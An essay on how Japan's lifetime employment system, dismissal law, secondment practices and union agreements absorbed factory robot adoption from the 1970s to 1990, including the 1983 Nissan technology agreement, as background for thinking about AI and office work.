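# What Japan's earlier automation waves suggest about how labor institutions absorb AI

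## How lifetime employment works and where it came from

Large Japanese manufacturers installed industrial robots from the 1970s on and dismissed few permanent staff as they did so. From the 1990s, the Japanese state spent heavily on roads, dams and ports while the economy stagnated. Whether either experience is a guide to how artificial intelligence will affect office jobs depends on how firms and governments managed it and who lost out. Answering both questions requires understanding how large Japanese firms employ people.

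Lifetime employment is the unwritten understanding in such firms that the company keeps its regular workers until the retirement age and that they do not quit. Regular workers have open-ended contracts and career prospects. The understanding does not cover non-regular workers, who are part-time, fixed-term and agency staff. In *Lifetime employment in Japan*, a short article that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in 1984, Koshiro described a "gentlemen's agreement" that neither statute nor collective agreement guarantees. In the definition he gave, the employer avoids layoffs "if possible", even in a depression, and employers made full use of that qualification after 1973.

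Large firms recruit mostly from each year's school and university leavers, who have few job skills, and choose them for how well they are likely to learn. The firm then trains them and raises their pay with each year of service. *Japan's Employment System and Public Policy* (Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, 2024) explains that the firm recovers its training costs, and employees receive the higher pay and a larger retirement allowance, only if employees stay for a long time. Firms select people for promotion late, so most of those hired in the same year keep a chance of advancing for many years. A 1998 survey that the institute cites found that university graduates in large Japanese firms worked 7.85 years on average before the first differences in promotion appeared, compared with 3.42 years in the United States and 3.71 in Germany. It took about 22 years for half of those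 hired together to have no further prospect of promotion, compared with nine in the United States.

Under lifetime employment, people join a company rather than take a particular job. Kuwahara (1984), in *Japanese Industrial Relations and Law with Reference to Introduction of High Tech*, argued that Japanese employees did not regard a particular job as their property, so most accepted orders to move to another. Companies accordingly used few job classifications. Nakamura (1993), in *Japanese Industrial Relations in an International Business Environment*, counted three for production workers at Honda's American plant and 95 at a traditional General Motors plant. He also noted that most Japanese employees, whatever their rank, received bonuses worth four to six months of regular earnings, which the firm and union negotiated each year. A company could therefore lower its wage bill in a bad year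 without cutting staff.

Management negotiated with an enterprise union, which organizes the regular staff of one company, both blue-collar and white-collar. Its members gain when the company does. Nakamura noted that a full-time union post was often a step toward becoming a manager. Kuwahara thought such unions held back at their members' expense, limiting their demands to what the company could pay even when inflation was lowering living standards.

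### Who had the promise

Kuwahara estimated that about 30 percent of the workforce had lifetime employment: civil servants and the male employees of large corporations. The rest were mostly women in part-time jobs and low-paid workers at subcontractors. He wrote that their function was to give employers people they could fire in a depression. But in the boom years of the 1960s and early 1970s, Koshiro wrote, fast-growing companies short of labor took on temporary workers, many from the countryside, and kept the good ones as "halfway" regular employees on lower pay.

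Women were largely outside the lifetime employment system. Employers expected them to interrupt their careers for children and so did not give them the series of assignments that led to better-paid posts. According to Nakamura, large firms opened the general managerial track only to men, with rare exceptions, before the Equal Employment Opportunity Law of 1986.

Estimates of lifetime employment depend on whether they count people by how long they have stayed at a firm or by the type of job they hold. Chuma (2002), in *Employment Adjustments in Japanese Firms During the Current Crisis*, used length of service. He classed a university graduate aged 50 to 54 as a lifetime employee if he had worked for the same firm for at least 27 years, and required longer periods for people who left school earlier. In 1980, male university graduates in firms with more than 1,000 employees were the only group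 in that age band in which more than half qualified. By 1994, more than half also qualified among high school graduates in firms of that size and university graduates in firms with more than 300 employees. By this measure, the practice was less widespread in 1980, when it was most famous, than in 1994. AOTS (2016), a Japanese industrial training body, reported that 50.1 percent of employed men and 24.3 percent of employed women aged 45 to 54 met a definition of lifetime commitment to one company in 2012, or 37.3 percent of both together. Matanle and Matsui (2011) attributed the lack of an agreed definition to the practice having no formal basis in employment law. "About a third of employees" is a fair summary, although the estimates behind it do not all count the same people.

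Long service is also common outside Japan. In the institute's comparison, 44.5 percent of Japanese workers had been with their employer for ten years or more, above the 29.1 percent in the United States but below the shares in France and Italy. Japan stands out because long service is concentrated among men in big firms, who averaged 15.4 years in 2016, compared with 10.0 for women in the same firms. Japanese men were also less likely to leave their employer than American men of the same age and schooling. Nakamura reproduced estimates from around 1979 that a 35-year-old man with a university degree had a 14.8 percent chance of leaving his job within a year in the United States and a 2.7 percent chance in Japan.

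### Why the promise needs a growing firm

Koshiro argues for most of his article that a firm of constant size cannot keep the promise of lifetime employment to everyone. He imagined a company with 55 employees in which a career lasts ten years and the wage rises by one unit with each year of service. He called this the stationary model, and its figures are as follows.

| Year of service | Employees | Wage per head | Total wages | Share who quit at the end of the year |
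|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 (retires) |
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 24 | 1/3 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 28 | 1/4 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 30 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 28 | 1/7 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 24 | 1/8 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 1/9 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1/10 |
| All | 55 | 4 (average) | 220 | |

Each year, one person in every grade below the top leaves after losing the competition with colleagues of the same age, and the single employee in the top grade retires. Everyone else moves up a grade and gets a raise, and the firm hires ten school leavers into the bottom grade. The firm still has 55 people, a wage bill of 220 and an average wage of 4, even though everyone who stayed now earns more. But only one in ten recruits stays until retirement.

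Koshiro calculated an annual separation rate of 19.3 percent by taking the unweighted average of the ten rates in the last column, including the zero. This counts the two people in the ninth year as much as the ten in the first. Of the 55 employees, nine quit each year, or 16.4 percent. Including the retiree, ten leave, or 18.2 percent. If the career lasts 30 years instead of ten, his average falls to 10 percent and the share of employees who quit each year falls to about 6 percent. None of this weakens his conclusion that a firm with no growth can maintain seniority pay and regular promotion only if people keep leaving before they reach the top.

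Suppose that nobody quits. The one senior employee retires, 54 people move up, and ten recruits arrive. After one year the firm has 64 employees and a wage bill of 274, a quarter more than before. If it keeps hiring ten people a year, within nine years it has 100 employees and a wage bill of 550, with ten people in every grade, including the top one, where there used to be work for only one. Without departures, the firm can keep the pyramid's shape only by hiring more people each year than the year before, which requires sales to keep rising.

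Koshiro's growth model describes the decades after about 1955. As companies expanded, everyone could expect to keep their job and be promoted. Managers also had reason to put market share ahead of return on investment, since market share kept the staff employed. Shareholders seldom objected, because friendly companies and institutions held much of the stock and did not press for high short-term profits.

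His third case, the stagnation model, begins with the oil crisis of 1973. When sales stop growing, the firm stops recruiting, its hierarchy shrinks, and it looks for ways to reduce its staff without dismissing anyone. A machine that replaces workers creates the same surplus of staff as a fall in sales, but it may also make the product cheaper and so help the firm grow. Koshiro's models therefore suggest watching a firm's sales at least as closely as its attitude toward its staff when it automates.

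### Strikes, a productivity movement and the courts

Large Japanese firms first built a version of lifetime employment around 1910, according to Koshiro, and the men in it had commonly moved from job to job for up to ten years before settling, usually after military service. Hiring straight from school became the norm only after the Second World War, when there was no conscription and large firms were expanding. This history does not fit well with the view, which Kuwahara attributed to some well-known scholars, that lifetime employment came from feudal loyalty and Confucian ideas of harmony. Moriguchi and Ono (2004), in *Japanese Lifetime Employment*, instead treated the institution as an outcome of a century of dealings among management, labor and government, reinforced by labor law, welfare policy and family norms. The decade after 1945 supports their view, because large Japanese employers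 dismissed many people and met fierce resistance.

In 1949 Joseph Dodge, an American adviser to the occupation authorities, imposed a budget that ended inflation and brought on a deep recession. The Asian Productivity Organization's *Manual on Labor-Management Relations* (2014) reports that cuts by the government and more than 1,000 major companies affected about 490,000 workers. Unions, legal since 1945, enrolled 55.8 percent of employees that year, the postwar peak. Strikes followed in coal, electricity, steel, silk and cars, and in 1951 employers lost about six million working days to them. Companies continued to fire workers routinely for some years. Chuma cites a government survey in which about 21 percent of the workers who left their jobs in 1954 had been fired. From the start of the high-growth period until the 1990s, that share never exceeded 10 percent.

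In a 1953 dispute at the carmaker Nissan, a left-wing union gave way to one that adopted higher productivity as its own aim. Shorrock's *Nissan*, a 1983 magazine report, draws on interviews with managers, workers and Saga Ichiro, a sociologist who had written a book on the strike. The original union was strong on the shop floor, where it controlled line speed, overtime and working conditions. During wage talks the company refused to negotiate, locked the workers out and fired several hundred, and the authorities arrested a number of union leaders. After about 100 days the union had run out of money and was defeated. A second union, which Shorrock says the company formed, signed a contract. Shioji Ichiro, who was rising in the new union, called on members in 1954 to accept deep pay cuts to help the firm.

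Nissan told Shorrock that this union had saved the company, while Saga called it totalitarian and said that almost all the workers he had interviewed were afraid of it. Both descriptions fit a union that let management decide the pace and organization of work in return for high wages and considerable job security. In 1983 the same union signed an agreement with Nissan on introducing robots.

Employers and government meanwhile looked for a general settlement. With American encouragement they set up the Japan Productivity Center in 1955, and it put forward three principles:

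- Higher productivity should expand employment in the long run, and government and business should together prevent surplus workers from becoming unemployed, through job relocation or other measures.
- Labor and management must cooperate in studying and discussing how to raise productivity in each company.
- Labor, management and consumers should share the gains fairly, in line with the state of the national economy.

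The first principle promises workers a job, though not necessarily the one they have, and makes the state partly responsible for providing it. This is a weaker promise than people often suppose. The second principle became joint consultation, in which management and unions regularly discuss plans, including those for new technology, before managers carry them out. The third gave unions a reason to want the new machines.

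The Japan Productivity Center itself prepared the Asian Productivity Organization's manual, which describes growing national agreement on the productivity movement, but even this account includes early opposition. Sohyo, the largest union federation, resisted the movement. A rival federation, Sodomei, joined with eight conditions, including that the movement should improve working conditions and real wages and that employers and government should take effective measures against job losses.

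None of this settled what would happen in an industry that was losing its market, as coal was to imported oil. Miners had already struck in 1953 at Miike, Mitsui's large coal mine on the southern island of Kyushu. In 1959 Mitsui named more than 1,200 Miike miners for dismissal, including union activists. The union rejected the list, and the company locked the miners out in January 1960. That spring, a second union broke away that was willing to cooperate with the company. The dispute drew supporters from all over the country and lasted until the autumn, when the miners lost and the dismissals stood.

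Militant unions lost at both Nissan and Miike, yet Koshiro credited union resistance to mass dismissals, along with the courts, with shaping the modern idea of lifetime employment. The defeated unions probably still had influence because a long stoppage is expensive even for a company that wins, and a company with growing orders had little to gain from risking another. This evidence cannot show how much of companies' later restraint came from the experience of those stoppages and how much came from growth, which made dismissals unnecessary anyway.

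The courts made it harder for employers to abandon this restraint. The Civil Code lets either side end an open-ended contract, and the Labor Standards Act requires only 30 days' notice or pay in its place. But judges began to strike down dismissals as abuses of the employer's right to dismiss. Hi-Stat Vox, a research column from Hitotsubashi University, dates the doctrine's establishment to the years since the 1970s. Yonezu's *Law of Dismissal in Japan* notes that the doctrine is now in Article 16 of the Labor Contracts Act, which requires a dismissal to have objectively reasonable grounds and be appropriate in general social terms.

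For dismissals on economic grounds the courts look at four things, which Chuma sets out:

1. whether the business really needs to reduce its workforce, for instance because it is running at a loss;
2. whether the employer has made every effort to avoid dismissals;
3. whether it has chosen the people to go by rational rules;
4. whether it has followed a valid procedure, including consultation with the workers' representatives.

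A firm that loses a dismissal case must take the employee back and pay the wages lost during the dispute. It cannot choose to pay severance instead.

The efforts that count under the second test include rotating staff, lending them to other firms, inviting volunteers to retire, and discharging temporary workers. A company therefore strengthens its legal position by letting its non-regular workers go first, so the doctrine protects regular employees partly by putting non-regular workers at greater risk. This division of risk existed before companies introduced robots.

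Lawyers disagree about how strict the dismissal rules are in practice. Sugeno and Yamakoshi examined both the case law and how firms handle dismissals, and concluded that the law was neither too strict nor too loose. The record of the 1970s tends to support their view.

### What firms cut first after 1973

The oil crisis of 1973 and 1974 ended the long boom and was the first full test of the promise of lifetime employment. According to Koshiro, most major firms took these steps, in roughly this order: they cut overtime, let temporary workers go, stopped recruiting and left vacancies open so that retirements and resignations reduced their workforce, and moved regular staff to other workshops and plants, then to subsidiaries and related companies. Deeply depressed industries such as shipbuilding and petrochemicals also ran voluntary retirement programs, which offered extra severance pay to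 employees who agreed to leave early.

According to government surveys that Chuma collected, half of manufacturing firms were reducing or stopping the recruitment of experienced workers in the first quarter of 1975, 20 percent were moving staff within the firm or lending them to others, and 7 percent were inviting retirements or discharging people. The 7 percent covers only those three months. From January 1975 to June 1978, about 20 percent of manufacturers with more than 1,000 employees, and around 30 percent of those with 100 to 999, either invited voluntary retirements or discharged full-time workers whom managers had picked out. Some 700,000 people in manufacturing lost their jobs in these ways, including about 150,000 whom managers had selected. Firms often prompt the retirements they call voluntary, and Chuma describes the "pats on the shoulder" by which they let employees know that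 they should apply.

Young people lost out because firms advertised fewer jobs. Vacancies for each high school leaver looking for work fell from 3.9 in 1974 to 1.7 in 1979.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a maker of ships and heavy machinery, went through the whole sequence. Koshiro reported that more than 10,000 workers left in the years after the crisis and that the company filled some of the gaps with part-timers at lower cost. Chuma's figures, which cover only male staff, show a fall of 10,290, or 13.1 percent, between 1973 and 1978 and a further 11,261 between 1978 and 1983, which is more than a quarter of the male workforce in ten years. He argued that the large companies in his sample made most of their reductions through softer methods that the official surveys did not count, which were moving workers permanently to other firms, leaving vacancies unfilled and hiring fewer graduates.

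Kanebo and Canon, two other companies in the same sample, worked under the same norms and dismissal law, but their staffing depended heavily on their markets. Between 1973 and 1978, Kanebo, a textile and cosmetics company, shed 67.5 percent of its male staff, while Canon, which was expanding in cameras and copiers, increased its male staff by 55.6 percent.

National unemployment peaked at only 2.2 percent in 1978. Manufacturing lost about 1.2 million jobs in the late 1970s, but wholesale and retail trade gained 1.3 million, services 1.2 million and construction half a million. From 1975, the state also paid part of the wages of surplus staff whom firms kept on. The promise of lifetime employment held as well as it did because the rest of the economy was still hiring when a large firm had to break it.

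### Secondment, transfer and the Center

Two of these measures have no close equivalent in most countries. Secondment (*shukko*) sends an employee to work at another firm while the original firm remains the employer. Transfer (*tenseki*) permanently moves the employment contract to the other firm. According to the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training, both spread in the second half of the 1970s, when slower growth made the pay of middle-aged and older employees a burden and large companies began placing them with subsidiaries and business partners.

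According to Chuma, a secondment normally lasts three or four years. For older employees, it often leads to a permanent transfer, in which the receiving firm takes over their contracts. In a 1999 survey, three quarters of sending firms guaranteed the employee's previous salary. It is less clear that employees consent freely. At a troubled retail chain where Chuma conducted interviews in 1999, staff had the right to refuse, but most accepted because they realized that being nominated had already ended their chances of promotion. At an instrument maker he visited, the union checked that each person had agreed, and the company cancelled the move at once if someone had not.

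A 1994 survey found that 90 percent of seconded workers went to firms in the same corporate group, so a group had nowhere to send workers when all its firms were in trouble. This happened in the export industries when the yen rose steeply after the 1985 Plaza Accord, an agreement among the largest economies to bring down the dollar. In March 1987 the labor ministry and the business federations founded the Industrial Employment Stabilization Center to arrange moves between unrelated firms. The Center was part of a government program for 300,000 jobs, according to its briefing slides (産業雇用安定センター, *雇用シェア説明会*). The industries that contributed its capital included shipbuilding, steel, coal, cars, electrical machinery and banking.

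The Center's stated aim is "labor mobility without unemployment". It has offices in all 47 prefectures and about 500 consultants, many of them on secondment from companies. It charges neither firms nor workers and is funded by employers' employment insurance premiums. In April 2026 the Center counted about 270,000 completed secondments and transfers since its founding (産業雇用安定センター, 2026). A sponsored feature in a business magazine the same year, *産業雇用安定センター40周年、その先へ* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special), gave the figure as more than 280,000.

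That is an average of roughly 7,000 moves a year. Chuma put the number of people on secondment in 1998 at 500,000, so the Center has always handled a small share of these moves, and large firms have placed most of their surplus staff through their own connections. Still, the Center responded quickly when the pandemic grounded airlines and emptied airports. It arranged 5,611 secondments in fiscal year 2021, up from 1,240 two years earlier.

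The Center's ordinary work has meanwhile shifted from temporary loans to permanent transfers, which made up 10,150 of the 11,907 moves it completed in fiscal year 2025. Even among employees formally on loan, many do not count on returning. The Center surveyed 1,000 seconded staff of larger companies in December 2025, and its published summary, 産業雇用安定センター's *「在籍型出向している従業員に対する意識調査」の結果概要*, reports that 23.7 percent expected to return to the firm that had sent them. Almost as many expected to stay where they were until retirement, 8 percent expected a transfer, and 40.3 percent did not know.

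## Robots in the factories, 1971 to 1990

An industrial robot is an automatic arm that its owner can reprogram for a different task, such as welding another model of car. American engineers developed the first in the early 1960s, but American carmakers were interested without adopting them widely. Kodaira (2024), in *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots*, traces Japan's robot industry to the 1970s, when electric drives and microprocessors became good enough for many Japanese machinery and electrical companies to start building robots. These companies sold their robots mainly to Japanese carmakers and electronics firms.

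Koshiro, whose models of lifetime employment appear above, also studied a carmaker he called X Motor Co. It installed its first robots in 1971, largely to do heavy, dangerous and monotonous work. Output was growing fast, and very few people were available for those jobs. Managers also expected the robots to improve quality and save energy and space. Because robots can switch between tasks, one line could weld several car models at once.

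A labor shortage explains the first robots better than the later ones. According to the company history of Kawasaki Robotics, an early Japanese manufacturer, customers stopped installing robots for a time after the 1973 oil crisis, but the 1979 crisis encouraged them to buy. By May 1980, Kawasaki had shipped 1,000 of its main model. Most robots therefore reached Japanese factories after the boom had ended, when manufacturers had already spent several years cutting staff.

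By then robots had become cheaper relative to workers. Tani (1987), in *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration*, considered the ratio of wages to robot prices one of the main reasons firms bought robots. His test of this across countries is fragile, because differences in wages accounted for about 81 percent of the variation in robot use among seven countries in 1984, but only 19 percent when he added the United States. The government also helped firms acquire robots through tax breaks, loans and a leasing scheme.

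Japan's robot industry association counted hand-operated manipulators and machines that repeat one fixed sequence as robots, which most other countries did not. Tani excluded both, and his total for Japan still rose from 1,000 in 1974 to 93,000 in 1985. The table gives his figures for four countries, along with changes in employment calculated from his counts of manufacturing workers.

| Country | Robots, 1980 | Robots, 1985 | Robots per 1,000 manufacturing workers, 1985 | Change in manufacturing employment, 1980–1985 |
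|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14,250 | 93,000 | 7.5 | +8.8% |
| United States | 3,400 | 20,000 | 1.0 | −4.8% |
| West Germany | 1,255 | 8,800 | 1.2 | −9.9% |
| United Kingdom | 371 | 3,017 | 0.5 | −20.6% |

Tani found that robot use grew at a similar pace in all the large economies he compared, about 47 percent a year, and that the United States was roughly four years behind Japan, which had started earlier. The value of Japanese robot makers' production rose from $140 million in 1978 to more than $3.6 billion in 1990, partly because the yen strengthened.

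### X Motor's 730 robots

X Motor, a carmaker that Koshiro does not name, had 730 robots by 1981. Ninety percent of them welded car shells in the body shops, and others did painting. The company signed an agreement with its union on new technology in March 1983, as Nissan did. Kamii's *自動車産業における経営管理と組合規制*, a study of management and union power finished in 1986, draws on his work at one plant of a carmaker he called Company A. Company A also had 730 robots in 1981, and its agreement has the same date as Nissan's, so it is reasonable to read the two accounts together.

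Koshiro estimated that one robot did the work of 0.7 workers per shift. The plant ran two shifts, so each robot replaced 1.4 workers and all 730 replaced 1,022, or 1.8 percent of the company's employees. A welding robot cost about 12 million yen, and a welder earned about 5 million yen a year. Each robot would therefore save the company 7 million yen a year in wages and recover its price in about 21 months, which fits Koshiro's statement that the investment paid for itself within two years. With a single shift, recovering the price would have taken almost three and a half years.

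This calculation leaves out maintenance, power and interest, and it is based on robots from about 1981. Kamii reports that the company began using robots in 1970, a year earlier than in Koshiro's account, and that they were unprofitable for several years. The company normally required a minimum return before it bought equipment, but it made exceptions for safety and for experiments. In one experiment, 15 robots and ten special machines on an assembly line did the work of 30 people across the day and night shifts. A manager told Kamii that the line had been a success in staffing but not in running time.

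A company that keeps its welders after installing robots still pays their wages. It saves money if the welders move to jobs it would otherwise have hired for, or if the robots do the work of people who have just retired. Both happened at X Motor. The robots reduced the body shop's workforce by 4 percent, and about the same percentage retired, so the shop needed to transfer few people, if any. About 100 workers moved to new assembly lines that used robots. The figure of 1,022 is theoretical, as Koshiro says, and is not a count of people who lost their posts.

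Growth made this much easier. Automation lowers demand for labor when machines take over tasks (the substitution effect) and raises it when cheaper production lets a firm sell more (the scale effect). Koshiro thought he saw both. The welding robots made cars better and cheaper, customers bought more of them, and employment in the body shops then rose somewhat, especially in skilled jobs such as operating and programming robots. Between 1970 and 1980, the company's output rose by 186 percent and its productivity by 139 percent. If productivity here means output per employee, the workforce grew by about a fifth despite heavy automation.

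Robots can have accounted for only a small part of that. They made up 2.6 percent of the value of the company's depreciable assets, and Koshiro warned that he could not separate their effect on productivity from that of other machinery, reorganized production and quality circles, the small groups in which workers discuss improvements. The case shows how a growing company absorbed a small displacement, but it is weak evidence of how it would have handled a large one.

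Other firms reported a similar pattern, with more variation. In a Labor Ministry survey published in 1981 and reproduced by Kuwahara, 64 percent of firms that had introduced microelectronics reported no change in the number of employees, 17 percent reported an increase and 14 percent a decrease. Among carmakers, 13 percent reported an increase and 36 percent a decrease, compared with 27 percent and 7 percent among makers of electrical machinery. In a 1983 Ministry of International Trade and Industry survey of 2,000 companies with at least 300 employees each, 62 percent had transferred workers because of robots, and few had discharged anyone. Kuwahara's account of the two surveys doesn't include the size of the changes or separate figures for small firms.

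### The agreement of March 1983

Nissan's union had accepted automation for decades and had often proposed it. Its officials welcomed the first welding robots because they spared members from working in awkward positions. By the early 1980s the company was also automating tasks that ordinary workers could do without strain, such as filling fuel tanks and radiators, and one official complained to Kamii that the company seemed to want to automate everything. Sales were no longer growing as they had. The union asked for a written agreement in the autumn of 1981 and got one a year and a half later.

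Shorrock offers a less flattering motive, citing the sociologist Saga, who thought the union leader Shioji drew his power from older members in minor administrative jobs, which robots and office machines might eliminate. In 1982 Shioji had assembly lines shut down several times to put pressure on the company, without telling the workers why. The two explanations are compatible, since protecting his supporters' jobs was also part of his role as a union leader.

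The agreement has eight clauses. In the first, both sides accept that technical progress is indispensable to the company and to society, and promise to introduce it smoothly with regard for its effects on employees. The eighth sets a one-year term that renews automatically unless either side gives a month's notice. Kamii prints the full text along with the union's original demands, so readers can see what the union gave up.

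| Subject | What the union asked for | What the company signed |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Consultation and agreement before any new technology comes in, and consultation on medium- and long-term plans | Clause 2: the company presents its plan, the expected effects on members and its countermeasures in advance, and consults the union under their 1955 agreement on joint consultation |
| Jobs | No dismissals, temporary layoffs or other changes to employment | Clause 3: no dismissals or temporary layoffs because of new technology |
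| Rank and pay | No demotions and no worse conditions | Clause 4: no demotions and no cuts in pay or conditions because of new technology |
| Safety | Full safety and health measures | Clause 5: the same |
| Training | Provisions on the placement and training of middle-aged and older workers | Clause 6: training in skills and safety for members in the workplace concerned, according to aptitude and ability |
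| Transfers | Respect for the worker's own wishes, and union agreement | Clause 7: full consideration of the worker's aptitude and ability, with training |
| Gains | Fair division among company, members and consumers | Nothing |

The union won protection for jobs, rank and pay, but failed to win a share of the gains. The productivity movement had promised workers a fair share since 1955, but Nissan did not put that promise into this contract. Members had to seek their share in the yearly talks on wages and bonuses. In the 1984 talks, the company made its acceptance of the union's bonus claim conditional on cooperation with that year's new microelectronic equipment, as well as with cost cutting and a sales campaign.

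It also mattered that the consultation clause did not include the word "agreement." Kuwahara explains that under joint consultation, unlike collective bargaining, an employer who has consulted sincerely may go ahead even if the union still objects. According to Kamii, Nissan's president thought that having to obtain the union's consent would infringe management's rights. The company also refused to bind itself to workers' wishes on transfers, because it feared that doing so would make new technology harder to introduce.

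At the plant where Kamii did his interviews in 1984, the union had a stronger position than this text implies. Managers met union officers when they planned, set up, tested and started a new installation, and in practice did not move to the next stage without the local branch's consent. The branch did its own cost calculations. It stopped a plan to automate seat loading because the job, though heavy, did not force workers into a bad posture and the machine would have made people redundant. It is unclear whether the branch stopped the plan before or after March 1983.

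That influence did not last. The company's results worsened, and in 1985 it obtained the right to order urgent overtime without the union's prior consent, sent supervisors to work at car dealers over the union's objections, and stopped paying for most union activity during working hours. In the spring of 1986 the union's leader lost the presidency of its federation and every other post. Kamii thought the union had no answer to the charge that its controls were making the company less competitive, partly because it had always presented itself as a champion of productivity. Clause 3 was more robust than the informal veto, but it forbids only dismissals "because of" new technology. A company that has both new machines and falling sales can usually attribute a surplus of workers to the fall in sales.

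Deutsch, in *International experiences with technological change*, called the Nissan document a rare example of a formal technology agreement in Japan. Most Japanese companies dealt with new machines through consultation and custom, without a special contract.

### Union policy beyond Nissan

In a survey published in 1984, the Japan Institute of Labor asked 554 unions about microelectronics. It found that 53.6 percent were generally in favor, 36.6 percent called the technology unavoidable and 2 percent were generally opposed. More than a third were therefore resigned to it. Klay reports in *How are Japanese unions responding to microelectronics-based automation?* that more than half had already held some form of negotiation over the technology, and that the unions expected surplus labor to be the biggest problem in both offices and factories. The unions' members were also mostly regular workers,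 who had the best protection.

State support made automation easier to accept. In 1977 the government extended its wage subsidy for surplus staff, the Employment Adjustment Subsidy, to firms whose surplus came from lasting changes in their industry. *The Evolution of Employment Forms and Labor Policies in Modern Japan* (2018), a lecture from Japan's labor policy institute, JILPT, argues that unions embraced new technology more readily in the 1970s and 1980s because companies reassigned workers and kept employment stable.

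Many union leaders regarded the Nissan agreement as only a beginning. The national federations agreed on prior consultation and job security, but according to Klay, their guidelines otherwise differed in ways that reflected whom they represented.

Domei, which had the most members in private companies, wanted an agreement on technology in every enterprise, with compulsory consultation from the design stage, shorter hours, higher incomes and lifelong training inside the firm. It took up the demand that Nissan had refused and called for a rule on distributing the gains fairly. It also asked for a national body in which unions, employers, government and representatives of the public would set the direction of science policy. Its call for real economic growth of 5 percent a year shows that Domei expected consultation to settle which workers moved to which jobs, but relied on growth to provide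 those jobs.

Sohyo, which organized many public employees, worried more about surveillance. It accepted that managers needed to track the overall progress of work by computer, but it wanted to bar them from using the data to judge an individual's performance or set their pay. It wanted any use of computer data about a person to require approval from both that person and the union. It also opposed pay differences based on how well people worked with computers.

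Denki Roren, the federation of electrical machine workers' unions, took the strictest position on jobs. Under its guidelines, if microelectronics would directly reduce personnel, member unions were to oppose the whole plan and prevent the company from carrying it out. Klay reads this as a signal that the unions might strike. The unions probably risked little by making the threat at the time, because electrical firms that introduced the technology were more often adding staff than losing it. The carmakers' unions, whose employers were more often shrinking, asked for less.

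### Who learned to run the robots

Robots of this period depended on people who could teach them. Kodaira describes the original method, in which an operator moved the arm through the job while the controller recorded the motion for the robot to repeat. By the 1980s operators wrote programs that combined recorded positions and paths. But the jointed arms were imprecise and differed slightly from one another, so someone still had to teach each robot its positions in the factory.

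Shop-floor workers could train for the new jobs. When X Motor bought its first robots, it sent maintenance and operating workers to the manufacturers for instruction, and they came back able to program the robots. Someone who had spent years welding car bodies already knew where the welds should go and what a bad one looked like. Some workers had accidents while programming robots, which made the government cautious.

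Training also meant preparing workers to make different products. The head of Canon's American company told Time for *How Japan Does It* that Canon had to put workers into new fields in order to automate, and had moved them from cameras to copiers to calculators while keeping everyone employed. Canon could do this because it was growing and had new products to make.

The number of displaced workers who became robot operators is unknown. Koshiro does not give it, and other evidence suggests that the best new jobs often went to different people. At Nissan's Zama plant, where robots did more than 90 percent of the work in the body shop, Shorrock saw a few people maintaining and operating them. Many of the company's new employees had a technical education and some knowledge of computers, and Saga described the new skilled workers as an emerging elite. He said that older skilled workers had been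 moved to other factories or demoted to less skilled jobs, and that many had become withdrawn and depressed. Kuwahara expected middle-aged and older employees to have trouble learning the new skills.

Saga estimated that Nissan had temporarily reassigned as many as 70 percent of workers at another plant, Murayama, at least once. That figure covers reassignments for any reason, and Saga was a critic of the company and its union. Still, it fits the official survey, which found that most large firms with robots had transferred workers. Automation left the employees who kept their jobs with lost trades and longer journeys to work, which counts of dismissals don't include.

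### Did outsiders absorb the losses?

Critics of the Japanese model argue that large firms could spare their regular workers because temporary and part-time staff, subcontractors, and competitors abroad bore the losses. This is plausible, since most workers had no lifetime employment. But to show that robots caused these losses, one would need to find the people who lost work when the robots arrived.

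Temporary workers are hard to find in the records of the robot boom. The older kind, who did the same factory work as regular employees for less pay, had been disappearing since the 1960s, according to JILPT. Married women working part time replaced them as the main group in low-paid, insecure jobs. Nissan still used seasonal workers in the early 1980s, when, Kamii mentions, foremen wrote work instructions simply enough for them to follow. A company could easily have hired fewer of them after installing robots, and its dismissal statistics would not have shown it. Koshiro's study has no figures on them, so this part of the objection remains untested at the company best known as a success.

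The evidence on subcontractors is better, and it is unfavorable to the carmakers. Tsuchida (1989), in *巨大自動車企業の地場産業の再編と労働者生活*, studied the suppliers of another carmaker, in the Mizushima district of Kurashiki in western Japan. Twenty-three firms had founded an industrial estate there in 1966, and 17 remained. The carmaker asked its suppliers to cut prices by 3 or 4 percent every year, and one supplier said firms that could not do so would get no more work. Some in the district expected that soon only three firms would be needed, one for each type of work.

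Those suppliers plainly bore part of the burden of keeping the carmaker competitive. But Tsuchida links their troubles to fiercer competition at home, the carmaker's weak output and the limits on car exports to the United States that began in 1981. Robots that weld bodies in the carmaker's plant replace its own welders, not a supplier's staff. They could hurt suppliers indirectly if the carmaker took work back to keep its surplus employees busy, but neither Koshiro nor Kamii reports that it did.

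Small firms also took in people whom large ones no longer wanted to pay. Large companies usually retired their staff at 55, and Time reported that more than three quarters of those retirees immediately found work at smaller companies, often suppliers of their old employer, at lower pay. At X Motor, retirements roughly matched the fall in body-shop staff, and some of them were early exits of this kind. A man who left at 55 for a lower-paid job at a parts maker counted as retired, although he was still working.

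Nissan also lent active employees to affiliated car dealers, beginning in 1968 with about 500 a year and reaching about 1,000 a year by the 1980s. Most came from the production lines and spent 18 months as salespeople. The union thought the practice burdened the factories and kept the dealers weak, but could not end it. The 1980s figure is close to Koshiro's 1,022, but it would be wrong to connect the two directly, because Kamii attributes the loans to poor sales. The loans do show that a large company with surplus factory workers could place a thousand of them elsewhere, and that those workers had little say.

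Foreign competitors are the hardest group to assess. More than 60 percent of the cars built at Zama were exported, so much of the growth that protected jobs there came from foreign customers. Nobody loses a job when a cheaper car attracts someone who would otherwise not have bought one, but if that buyer would otherwise have chosen an American or British car, the scale effect in Japan is matched by lost work elsewhere. Japanese unions recognized this problem. Domei feared that rapid automation would isolate Japan, and it called for international labor standards.

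Between 1980 and 1985, manufacturing employment rose in Japan and fell in the United States, West Germany and Britain, as the critics would predict. This does not prove them right, because those three countries also went through a deep recession in the early 1980s. The dollar was very high for much of that time, which hurt American manufacturers whatever machines the Japanese used. Britain lost a fifth of its manufacturing jobs, with losses across many industries in which Japanese robots had no part. Robots probably protected some Japanese jobs at the expense of foreign carworkers, but these figures do not show how many.

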